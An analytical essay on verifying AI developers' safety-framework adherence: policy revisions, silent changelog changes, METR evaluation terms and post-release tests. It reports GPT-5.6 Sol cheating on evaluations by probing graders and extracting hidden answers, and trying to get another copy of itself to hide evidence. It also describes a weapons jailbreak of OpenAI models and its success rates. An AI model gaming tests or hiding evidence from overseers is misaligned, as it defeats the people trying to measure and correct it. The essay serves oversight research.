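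Anthropic probably did not break its policy, because version 2.2 was in force at the launch. Anthropic also says it applied ASL-3 to Opus 4 as a precaution, before it was sure the model needed it. Greenblatt's complaint is better understood as one about how a company should revise its promises than as a claim that Anthropic broke them.

### Version 3.0 and the pledge to pause

The February 2026 revision was much larger. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) begins with a "public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards in place. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, explains that Anthropic had committed to pause if it could not implement those safeguards in time.

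Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaces this with two lists. One contains the safeguards that Anthropic plans to adopt whatever its competitors do. The other contains more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" alone. It now promises to delay a model only in two situations, and only if the model could compress two years of AI progress into one:

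- Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It will then delay until it matches their overall reduction in risk.

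Anthropic says it will often lack the information to know whether either situation applies. Outsiders will have even less, so they could rarely show that Anthropic was obliged to delay. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) adds that the company "would strongly consider" pausing in other cases too. Anthropic may be sincere, but it could keep this promise without ever pausing.

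In return, Anthropic promised regular Risk Reports and a public roadmap of safety goals, though it says the goals are not "hard commitments". The policy also calls for an outside reviewer to check, about once a year, whether Anthropic followed its main procedures. That would answer some questions about adherence that outsiders can now only guess the answers to.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite in its announcement:

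- Tests often can't show whether a model has crossed a threshold. Its models pass most of the quick biology tests, so Anthropic can't argue that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that the risk is high.
- Governments have been slower to act on AI safety than it hoped.
- The strictest safeguards may be impossible for one company. Anthropic cites the research organisation RAND, which considers security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible".

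Anthropic makes the fair point that it could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy. Holden Karnofsky's remark about the pressure to declare that models lack dangerous abilities suggests another way a company could keep a strict written policy while avoiding its consequences.

But these reasons don't explain why Anthropic dropped the old policy's commitment to pause if it couldn't build the safeguards. The explanation is an argument in version 3.0 that if careful developers pause while others continue, the least careful ones will set the pace and the world may be less safe. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen".

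The argument may be right, but any developer that considers itself more careful than its rivals can make it. If they all do, each will wait for the others to pause. Anthropic's promise to delay when its competitors are also safe is meant to reduce this problem, but it requires strong evidence about all of them, which might never exist.

Anthropic had also loosened the pledge earlier. In version 1.0, it committed to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever it could not comply with the required safety procedures. In version 2.0, if it could not implement the ASL-3 safeguards immediately, it would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels", and two executives could approve temporary measures. Zhu found no mention of this change in Anthropic's account of the revision. Anthropic wrote in the changelog that it was "maintaining" its commitment not to train or deploy models without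 adequate safeguards.

### The Frontier Compliance Framework

Gallagher suspects that Anthropic wrote its separate framework for SB 53 because a thinner document is easier to comply with. Anthropic says it wants to keep the Responsible Scaling Policy focused on the worst risks and deal with legal requirements elsewhere, and both explanations could be true.

Anthropic published four versions of its compliance framework between 19 December 2025 and 24 July 2026. It describes the changes in a changelog, but Zhu found that the company had removed the first three versions from the website that hosted them. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, when the first version applied. On 2 March it revised the risk tiers in all four of its risk categories "to better align with our evolving threat models and capability assessments". Someone checking whether Anthropic followed its legally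 binding framework in February can learn from the changelog that the tiers later changed, but can't read the original tiers on that website.

Promises can also move between the two documents. In version 2.2 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed to developing plans for security audits, and expected them to include independent testing by renowned experts. Version 3.0 does not contain this passage. In the July compliance framework, Anthropic says more vaguely that it regularly tests its security controls and has them independently reviewed. The promise is now less specific but may be easier to enforce. Anthropic did not mention the move in its account of version 3.0, so someone who read only the policy could easily conclude that the promise had disappeared.

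### Measuring silent changes

Examples like these show that changelogs can be incomplete, but not how often they are. Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, tried to measure this. The study collects the safety frameworks of 12 developers, seven of which had published more than one labelled version. It compares 12 pairs of consecutive versions and covers 710 commitments, including those added in the later version.

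The method has three steps:

1. Find each commitment in the older text and its counterpart in the newer one. A commitment is any statement that binds the developer to a practice, whether the wording is "must" or only "may".
2. Decide whether the change is material. It is if it alters the commitment's scope, its threshold or trigger, who has to act, how strong the obligation is, what the developer will disclose, or what follows from a result.
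3. Check whether someone who read only the developer's account would know that the commitment had changed, and in which direction. If so, the change is announced. If the account identifies the commitment or the type of commitment but not the direction or substance of the change, the change is partly announced. Otherwise it is silent.

The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that readers could not learn about from the account. On the strict reading, a partly announced change counts as silent. On the lenient reading, it doesn't. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy made 86 material changes to version 2.2, of which 28 were announced, 31 partly announced and 27 silent. The two rates are therefore

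strict: (27 + 31) / 86 = 58 / 86 ≈ 67%

lenient: 27 / 86 ≈ 31%.

The table gives the results for the eight pairs where the developer published some account of the revision. The other four pairs are from xAI, which published no account of its revisions.

| Revision | Material changes | Silent, strict reading | Silent, lenient reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 44 (56%) | 12 (15%) |
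| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 58 (67%) | 27 (31%) |
| OpenAI Beta to 2 | 42 | 24 (57%) | 10 (24%) |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 24 (75%) | 13 (41%) |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 13 (48%) | 3 (11%) |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 54 (67%) | 34 (42%) |
| Microsoft 1 to February 2026 | 21 | 18 (86%) | 13 (62%) |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 17 (71%) | 6 (25%) |
| All eight | 392 | 252 (64%) | 118 (30%) |

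Longer accounts were not clearly better. Google DeepMind described version 3.0 in 863 words and version 3.1 in 358, but the shorter account, a list of six changes, covered a larger share of what had changed.

Even the changes that count as announced can be hard to find. In version 2.2, Anthropic said it would "delete model weights" in some circumstances, but version 3.0 drops this. The study treats the change as announced because Anthropic explained that it was replacing its old commitments with "more realistic" ones. A reader of that explanation would know that Anthropic had loosened some of its strictest promises, but probably not that this was one of them.

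### Were the changes mostly weakenings?

Of the 306 material changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it elsewhere. The frameworks also added 173 new commitments, 57 of them Meta's, and including these lowers the share to about 48%. The study counts a commitment as weakened if it became stricter in one way and looser in another, but leaving out these mixed cases lowers the 75% only to 70%.

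A weaker commitment is not necessarily a worse policy. The count measures how the promises changed, not how much danger resulted. It gives the same weight to Anthropic's dropped promise to pause training and to Microsoft's decision to discuss improvements to its framework every twelve months instead of every six.

On the strict reading, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings, and the pattern held in seven of the eight pairs. On the lenient reading, 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings were silent. Developers were about as likely to leave out a strengthening completely as a weakening, but they more often described weakenings vaguely.

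Zhu considers two explanations for the gaps. The people who write a changelog may describe the themes they had in mind and overlook individual commitments. This would explain why changelogs are incomplete, but not why the gaps favour the company. Companies may also prefer to talk about what they have added, which would explain why the gaps favour them. Neither explanation requires an intention to conceal, and Zhu explicitly draws no conclusion about motives.

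### How reliable are the figures?

The study has one author, who designed the rules and settled the disputed cases, and no other person coded the changes independently. A Claude model assisted with the first round of coding, and Claude models carried out the later checks. Anthropic's own models therefore helped to grade Anthropic, which is awkward. There is no sign that this helped the company, whose version 3.0 came out slightly worse than average, but human coders would make the results more convincing.

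The models agreed well on whether a change was material, but less well on whether it was announced. On the second question, two other Claude models scored 0.59 and 0.60 against Zhu's codes for a sample of 50 commitments, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Both scores are below 0.667, the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. Most of the disagreements were about whether a change was announced or only partly announced.

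The lenient rate fell from 53% to 30% after Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, while the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. So the finding that readers can't fully learn about most changes is fairly stable, but the share of changes that developers left out altogether is much less certain.

The rates also depend on how finely one divides the text. If a company rewrites a paragraph containing three promises and doesn't mention it, that counts as three silent changes. When Zhu counted sections instead of commitments, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%. No comparable study of other industries exists, so it is unknown whether AI developers are unusually bad at disclosing changes.

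### OpenAI's April 2025 revision

Companies sometimes disclose their most controversial changes, as OpenAI did when it revised its Preparedness Framework. Item 11 of the twelve-item changelog says that OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind made a similar change in September 2025, allowing itself to consider how much risk a model adds to what competitors' models already pose. With version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic became the third leading developer within a year to make some of its decisions depend on its rivals.

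Such a clause makes adherence harder to judge. If OpenAI released a High model with lighter safeguards than its framework normally requires, an outsider would have to find out whether a rival's release had triggered the clause before calling it a breach.

OpenAI's changelog omits some less conspicuous changes. The earlier Beta framework committed OpenAI to "continue to enable external research and government access" to models for testing. The new version keeps only a discretionary clause about outside evaluation. Zhu also found no mention of a new footnote, under which a model made by fine-tuning or compressing another will ordinarily need no extra safety measures if the original was below High. Both changes directly affect claims of breach. For example, a critic who remembered the Beta text might accuse OpenAI of breaking a promise on government access that it had already dropped.

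### Redlines, archived copies and file hashes

The most reliable way to avoid this mistake is to compare the texts themselves. A redline makes this easy. Anthropic is the only developer in the study that publishes them, and it has done so for five of its eight revisions. (Zhu writes "seven", but the study's own list of versions has eight.)

Anthropic described the version 3.1 revision as "two minor updates" plus smaller edits for style and clarity. Zhu found five material changes, four of which weakened a commitment. The redline marks all five, but Anthropic's written summaries fully identify only three.

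In version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic promised that "separate internal reviewers" would comment on each Risk Report. By version 3.4, it promised only to "solicit comprehensive internal feedback". In the only related changelog entry between those versions, Anthropic wrote that it had addressed "how we use internal feedback on Risk Reports", without mentioning that it had dropped the promise of separate reviewers.

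Anthropic did not publish a redline for version 3.0, the policy's largest revision. The two-sentence changelog entry calls the update "a comprehensive rewrite" and links to the announcement. This barely fulfills Anthropic's promise, in the same document, to "record the differences from the prior draft in the Change Log". A redline might not have helped much, because almost every line is marked when a company rewrites a whole document. Readers needed a list of the old commitments and what had happened to each.

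If the company doesn't publish a redline, an outsider can make one from saved copies of the two versions. The Internet Archive keeps dated copies of many web pages and files. Fourteen of the files in Zhu's collection came from there.

Copies with the same version number can differ. The study found nine files that a developer had replaced without changing the version label. Most of the differences were trivial, such as corrected spelling, but two changes to Meta's version 1.1 were material. Meta had originally applied its framework to models that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced ones. By 28 March 2025 it had deleted "match or", so the framework no longer covered a model that only equalled the most advanced ones.

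A file hash solves this problem. It is a short string of characters that a program computes from a file, and changing even one comma in the file produces a different string. If two people's copies have the same hash, the copies are identical. Zhu publishes a hash for every document collected for the study.

A hash doesn't show when a company published the file or whether a change matters. When OpenAI replaced its framework file in June 2025, it changed only punctuation and a duplicated passage, but the new file has a different hash. An outsider therefore needs a dated archive copy to establish which version was in force, a hash to identify that version, and a redline to see what changed.

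### Why a duty to justify is not enough

SB 53 requires developers to publish a changed framework and a justification within 30 days, which gives outsiders some of this information but not the most useful part. Zhu notes that signatories of the EU's code must add a changelog describing how and why the framework changed, and send each update to the EU's AI Office within five business days.

A company can explain why it changed something without revealing what it changed. When Microsoft moved its regular discussion of improvements from every six months to at least every twelve, its changelog said it was "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations". A reader can't tell from this whether the discussions became more or less frequent. Google DeepMind announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions of dangerous abilities. In one definition, it had removed the example of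 progress doubling, leaving only "substantially accelerating from historical rates".

So far there is no sign that the new duty to justify changes has made them more visible. The strict rate was 60% for the three revisions completed before SB 53 took effect and 67% for the five completed afterwards, though eight revisions are too few to show that things got worse.

Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every material change to a commitment and say whether it makes the commitment stronger or weaker. Zhu says a redline would satisfy this requirement, but that seems too generous, because the redline for version 3.1 left the direction of two changes unclear. A list would be better, although companies would still decide which changes were material, and some would leave out awkward ones. Anyone with both versions of the policy could catch such an omission without access to the company's test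 results or meeting minutes.

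## METR's reports on OpenAI and Anthropic models: what evaluation partners can vouch for

Anyone can compare two versions of a policy, but outsiders usually need the developer's cooperation to check a test result, and evaluation partners get some of it. METR has worked with developers since 2023, and its *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports up to September 2026. METR produced twelve of them in partnership with the developer and the other three, all on Chinese models, without company involvement. METR accepts no payment for this work, though developers give it access to their models and tokens to run them.

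How much a partner's report can prove depends on what the developer let the partner see and publish. METR's terms have varied a lot on both.

### Three OpenAI models

METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The table compares the terms on which METR evaluated three OpenAI models. Most of the details come from OpenAI's system cards, which describe METR's work on o3 and GPT-5, and from METR's own report on GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026).

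| | o3 (April 2025) | GPT-5 (August 2025) | GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time allowed | 15 days | 3 weeks | Not stated |
| Version | Earlier snapshots from training | GPT-5 Thinking | Final version and a "railfree" one, apparently without the usual safeguards |
| Access to the model's reasoning | None mentioned | In some assessments | Raw chain of thought |
| Internal information | Some of OpenAI's test results, with context | All the key background METR asked for | Questionnaire answers, benchmark scores and internal incidents |
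| OpenAI's right over METR's text | Not mentioned | Approval before publication | Approval before publication |
| Time horizon | 1 hour 30 minutes | 2 hours 15 minutes | No robust figure |
| METR's conclusion | Results do not indicate significant catastrophic risk | Three dangers unlikely, with some margin | Could not fully automate AI research; below Critical in self-improvement |

The three dangers for GPT-5 were that it would speed up AI researchers more than tenfold, that it would mislead researchers about its abilities or sabotage their work, and that it could copy itself and survive outside human control.

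Better access let METR check GPT-5 more closely than o3. It saw nothing in o3's outputs that suggested sandbagging, but it warned that sandbagging wouldn't necessarily show there. With GPT-5 it could also look at some of the reasoning. An automated monitor found no clear evidence of sandbagging in 789 runs. METR's staff also read transcripts and found that the model sometimes knew it was in a test, and once it correctly named the METR task it was working on. Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown* quotes Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, as saying that more access and better methods had allowed "a more meaningful evaluation than with past models".

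### How to score a model that cheats

METR had better access to GPT-5.6 Sol than in any of its earlier evaluations, but the resulting measurement was its least useful so far. The model cheated more often than any public model that METR had evaluated with the same agent software. In one task, it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the tests that would grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

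Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take a person 16 hours. It solves two honestly, gets five right by cheating and fails three. If cheating counts as failure, the model succeeds 20% of the time, so its time horizon is below 16 hours. If cheating counts as success, it succeeds 70% of the time and its horizon is above 16 hours. Throwing out the five cheating attempts gives a success rate of 40%, based on half the data.

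For GPT-5.6 Sol, this choice changed the estimate by a factor of more than 20.

| How METR treated cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The top of the middle range is more than five years of full-time human work. The range is so wide because discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. METR has few long tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged its collection in January, only 31 of the 228 tasks took a person eight hours or longer.

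Counting cheating as failure is reasonable for measuring how useful a model is. But it risks underestimating a model's abilities when the goal is to judge danger, because a model that cheated on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly.

METR considers none of the three figures robust, so it based its conclusion on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. METR saw much more of this model than it had of o3, but had to rely more on OpenAI's own numbers.

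METR's conclusion also covers less than OpenAI's. OpenAI had judged that GPT-5.6 did not even reach High in self-improvement, but METR gave an opinion only about Critical. METR's statement could therefore be true even if OpenAI was wrong about High.

### What a summary can leave out

Most people learn about METR's findings from a summary, often one written by the developer. OpenAI stated in the o3 system card that it had written the description of METR's report itself. According to a Future of Life Institute table on external testing, OpenAI showed evaluators its GPT-5 summaries to confirm the facts, but had the final say on what went into the card.

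METR concluded that it couldn't measure GPT-5.6 Sol reliably, and that other evidence made a large jump in ability unlikely. A summary could mislead readers by saying only that METR estimated a time horizon of 11.3 hours with its standard method and does not believe that the model meets the Critical threshold. Both statements would be true, but a reader would naturally assume that METR had measured the model successfully and based its conclusion on the measurement. The figure would also put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out.

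Quoting METR's phrase "a reassuring sign" out of context could mislead readers in the same way. METR was reassured that OpenAI had detected and reported overt misbehaviour, including the model's attempts to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. METR added that it might worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, because that model could have learned to avoid detection.

Small omissions can also mislead readers about what an evaluation covered. OpenAI wrote in the introduction to its section on outside testing that assessors had received early snapshots of o3 as well as the final launch candidate. A few paragraphs later, it wrote that METR had evaluated "earlier checkpoints". Someone who read only the introduction could easily believe that METR had tested the model the public got. The press also drops qualifiers. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol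 cheats on software tests* describes the cheating rate as the highest among all publicly tested models, but METR compared only models it had run with one particular set of agent software.

A developer's summary can also be fair. In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI included METR's awkward point that if METR had found a serious risk from internal use or theft of the model, the best time to act would already have passed. According to the Future of Life Institute's table, outsiders finished testing GPT-5 only after OpenAI had deployed it broadly inside the company.

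### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR also assesses reports in which Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe through sabotage. The terms below come from METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) and *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026).

| | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Time taken | 67 days, from 20 August to 26 October 2025 | 21 days, from 11 February to 4 March 2026 |
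| What METR assessed | Successive drafts of Anthropic's report | The draft of 11 February and a revision of 3 March |
| Evidence about reasoning | Answers about training pressure on the chain of thought | Answers about whether the model reasons openly when it cheats |
| Other internal information | Unredacted report, internal review, sample test data, one staff interview | Unredacted report, internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions |
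| Anthropic's right over the text | Review before publication; it changed nothing | A general veto; METR reworded one minor point |
| Conclusion | Agrees that the risk is low | Agrees that it is "very low but not negligible", but finds several supporting claims weak |

Both reviews began after Anthropic had released the models, so neither could have affected the decision to release them.

The 2025 review shows why a partner should question what the company tells it. METR gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, including that it had not penalised the model for writing about misbehaviour in its chain of thought. Anthropic first answered that the training pressure on the chain of thought was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

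Two months earlier, METR had relied on a similar assurance from OpenAI that GPT-5 had been under no direct training pressure to hide misaligned reasoning. That may be correct, but Anthropic's experience shows that a company can unintentionally give a wrong answer. METR tried to guard against this with Anthropic by asking the company to show its answers to employees, and by interviewing staff who had not seen them. It had managed only one interview by the time it published.

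In 2026 METR found a discrepancy between two of Anthropic's own documents. Anthropic argued in its sabotage report that Opus 4.6 could not replace an entry-level researcher, partly because none of 16 staff surveyed thought it could do so within three months, even with better tools. But according to the system card, three of the 16 had originally said this was likely and two had said it was already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them. METR thinks the follow-up may have pressured them. Anthropic may also have cleared up a real misunderstanding, but readers who see only "0 of 16" can't tell that anyone changed their answer.

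In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR (2026) agreed, but its main criticism was that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate. Anthropic had, for instance, counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on Anthropic's evidence alone. It agreed because of evidence that had appeared since Opus 4.6's release, including its own evaluations and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

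### The right to block a report

METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team, as did its November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR understood informally that OpenAI was checking for confidential information, and says it changed no conclusions in response to the review. It also acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information.

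The deletions METR has described seem harmless. Sato, commenting on METR's behalf, said it removed details of the checklist, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report from its GPT-5 evaluation. None of these deletions affected its conclusions.

The bigger problem is that outsiders see only the reports that developers allow. If METR evaluated ten models and found serious problems with two, and the developers blocked those two reports, outsiders would see eight favourable reports and might think METR never finds anything serious. There is no public sign that this has happened, but a blocked report would leave little public evidence. Anthropic's terms for the Opus 4.6 review partly solved this. Anthropic could veto publication, but METR was free to say throughout that a review was under way, so people could have asked why if the report had never appeared.

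METR got better terms for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. None of the four had the right to approve the report, but each could redact its own information or withdraw silently before approving its disclosures. METR admits that its need for good relationships with the companies influenced how hard it resisted redactions. In some cases it left out unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR's own work was thus subject to the "soft pressure" that Rif Saurous described to the California Senate. METR deserves credit for disclosing this, since few readers would have guessed it.

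The improvement did not apply to every project. METR published that report in May, but in June OpenAI again had the right to approve what METR wrote about GPT-5.6 Sol.

### What the statement proves

METR's report on Sol is strong evidence that METR tested the final version of the model, with access to its raw reasoning, and got the results it describes. METR would gain little by inventing a test, and OpenAI could easily expose the fabrication.

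The report is much weaker evidence that OpenAI followed its Preparedness Framework. METR could find a model safe even if OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group had never met to discuss it. METR warns that its evaluation "shouldn't be interpreted as robust formal oversight".

METR came closer to checking adherence in its 2025 review, when it asked Anthropic whether anyone had blown the whistle about the risk report or the documents behind it. Anthropic replied that it had received no reports of noncompliance with its Responsible Scaling Policy related to sabotage risks. This is useful, but it is Anthropic's own account. To check adherence, a partner would need dated records of decisions as well as access to the model, and the developer would have to give it a different assignment.

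### When no partner is named

The Future of Life Institute compared outside testing of eight companies' models from 2025. Much of its information comes from the companies' answers to a survey.

| Company and model | Outside testers it names | Longest access | Testers' right to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Nine, including METR | 2 to 3 weeks | After OpenAI's review; freely for tests of the released model |
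| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research | Not given | After Anthropic's review |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 3 to 5 weeks | Not given; Google's staff write the internal reports |
| xAI, Grok 4 | None | Over 5 weeks | After xAI's review |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | A Chinese government research academy | Not given | Freely after release |
| Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba | No outside testing mentioned | Not given | Not given |

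xAI reports the longest access of any company in the table, but nobody can ask its testers whether this is true, because xAI doesn't name them. An unnamed partner adds almost nothing to the developer's own claim that testing took place.

When a company doesn't name an outside tester, watchdogs often treat the omission as a failure of transparency, and sometimes as a hint that no outsider tested the model. The transparency criticism is usually fair if the company has promised to explain the role of outsiders, as PauseAI argued about Gemini. Inferring that there was no outside testing is riskier, because Google turned out to have had outside testers for Gemini 2.5 Pro, although the UK institute got the model late. The Future of Life Institute writes "Not Mentioned" for Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba, which doesn't rule out an undisclosed test.

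There are several innocent reasons why a partner might be missing:

- **Confidentiality.** Even within METR, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are working on, and they discuss it by codename, METR (2026) explains.
- **Capacity.** METR spent 67 days on its first Anthropic review, while OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 only 28 days apart. METR also has other work, such as its investigation of the Hugging Face hack, which appears in METR's *Featured Research*.
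- **A refusal.** A partner may dislike the terms, or expect to learn little from a minor update. The EU's code allows for this by excusing signatories that can't secure a qualified evaluator after reasonable efforts.

METR's list of evaluation reports also omits some of what METR has measured. It has no entry for Claude Opus 4.6, although METR had estimated that model's time horizon.

The absence of an evaluation partner is more informative when the company normally names one. METR lists reports on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol, but none on GPT-5.3-Codex, which came between them. OpenAI's defence in that dispute depended on the model lacking long-range autonomy, and autonomy is METR's speciality. OpenAI may not have asked METR for an evaluation, METR may have been too busy preparing its Frontier Risk Report, which began 11 days after the release, or METR may have measured the model without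 writing a separate report. OpenAI could make these gaps easier to interpret by stating in each system card which partners it approached and which of them declined.

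## Tests after release that contradict the developer

Once a developer has released a model, anyone with an account can test it and, unlike evaluation partners, publish the results without the developer's permission. Some of these results contradict the developer's claims about what the model could do or what its safeguards would stop. Often the two sides have measured different things, so these contradictions can be weaker evidence against the developer than they seem.

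### o3 on FrontierMath

OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 in December 2024. Its chief research officer, Mark Chen, said in a livestream that o3 could score over 25% on FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, while every other model scored below 2%. According to Crouse's *OpenAI's o3* (2025), Epoch AI, the research institute that created FrontierMath, tested the released model and reported on 18 April 2025 that it scored about 10%.

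At least three things differed between the two tests:

- **The model.** OpenAI explained that it had "tuned for speed" the o3 it released, as Gülen (2025) reports in *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”*.
- **The computing power.** Chen had said that the 25% came from "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning that OpenAI let the model do far more computation on each problem.
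- **The problems.** The main private set now has 290 problems and dates from 28 February 2025, according to Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026). OpenAI made its claim two months before that set existed.

A score of 10% on 290 problems has a 95% range of roughly 7% to 13%, so chance is not a good explanation for why the released model fell so far short of 25% on those problems. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much each of the three differences contributed.

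Chen's claim may well have been true of the model he was describing. But four months later OpenAI sold a different model under the same name, and customers who remembered the 25% figure would have expected too much of it.

Epoch is free to publish its results on any model, but its independence also has limits. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 of the problems, and can see them and their solutions except for a holdout set. A company with the solutions could train on them, though there is no sign that OpenAI did so here. A score on the holdout problems alone would be more convincing than either published figure.

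### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

In September 2026 the ARC Prize foundation published two very different scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same day. Its benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, is a set of simple video games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize tested Astra with two harnesses (the software that connects a model to a game) and reports the results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

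The Standard harness carries only the model's written notes from one move to the next and discards the rest of its reasoning. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own context management, which preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses the conversation when it gets long.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
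| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Both headline figures are correct. Astra scored 62.7% under conditions that ARC Prize can apply to every company's models, and 99.9% with the features OpenAI built for Astra. The scores also come from different effort settings, because ARC Prize reports the best score for each harness. At maximum effort, the gap is 36 points.

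OpenAI had argued for the second kind of test before Astra came out. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, July 2026) explained that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after each action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. Changing both settings raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an obvious interest in the higher score, but its argument has merit because it uses these settings in ChatGPT and Codex.

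Many people mistakenly compare Astra's 99.9%, from OpenAI's launch page *GPT‑6 Astra*, with Sol's 7.8%, which came from a different harness, called Standard. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says the outlet's own launch coverage made the same comparison. These figures make Astra's score look nearly thirteen times as high as Sol's, but on the Standard harness it was about eight times as high.

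A company that overstates its model's score at maths or games has oversold a product, but it hasn't broken a safety framework. Understating what a model can do is more dangerous. Suppose Larch's framework requires extra safeguards for any model that scores 80% on a hacking test, and Larch uses a harness that discards the model's reasoning. A model like Astra might score 63% and be released without the extra safeguards, although customers with a better harness could get nearly 100%. It is therefore important if an outsider gets a much higher score from a released model than its developer reported. The developer may have run its test exactly as promised, but it would have to explain why its score was so much lower.

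### NBC News and OpenAI's safeguards

*ChatGPT safety systems can be bypassed to get weapons instructions* (NBC News, October 2025) described a jailbreak, or way around the safeguards, that worked on several OpenAI models. The reporters obtained hundreds of responses with instructions on subjects such as explosives and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

| Model | Who could use it | Attempts | Success rate |
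|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | ChatGPT users | 20 | 0% |
| GPT-5-mini | ChatGPT users who had reached their GPT-5 limit | Not given | 49% |
| o4-mini | ChatGPT users who preferred the older model | Not given | 93% |
| oss-20b and oss-120b | Anyone, by download | 250 | 97.2% |

OpenAI had said that o4-mini passed its "most rigorous safety program" before release. When NBC News sent OpenAI the findings, a spokesperson replied that requests like those in the tests violate its usage policies, that it constantly refines its models, and that it runs events to find vulnerabilities. The spokesperson didn't dispute the results. They are compatible with OpenAI's earlier claim, because a model can pass a rigorous programme and still fail against a particular jailbreak.

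Abdullahi (2025), in *OpenAI Models Caught Handing Out Weapons Instructions*, saw "a worrying gap" between OpenAI's safety goals and how its models withstand misuse. That is fair, but a developer can fall short of its safety goals without breaking its framework. In the system card for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI reported that its Safety Advisory Group had placed both models below High in every tracked category. The framework's safeguards for High models therefore didn't apply to o4-mini. To establish a breach, a critic would have to show that OpenAI skipped some other step, or misjudged the model's abilities so badly that its assessment could not have been genuine.

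Stef Batalis, a biotechnology researcher at Georgetown University, reviewed ten answers about bioweapons from oss-120b. She found that individual steps often appeared correct, but they seemed to come from different sources and would be unlikely to work together. OpenAI's framework is about severe harm, and although the model had broken its rules on what to answer, it had not clearly given anyone a usable weapon.

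NBC News also tried the jailbreak on the latest major versions of Claude, Gemini, Llama and Grok, all of which refused. This doesn't show that these models were safer overall, because the reporters were using a technique they had found to work on OpenAI's models. Another technique might have worked on the others and failed on OpenAI's.

### FAR.AI and Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's policy required safeguards that would make Claude Opus 4 "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" it for dangerous weapons, and in its May 2025 report the company said it believed it had met this standard. The main safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate AI models that check questions and answers and block the dangerous ones.

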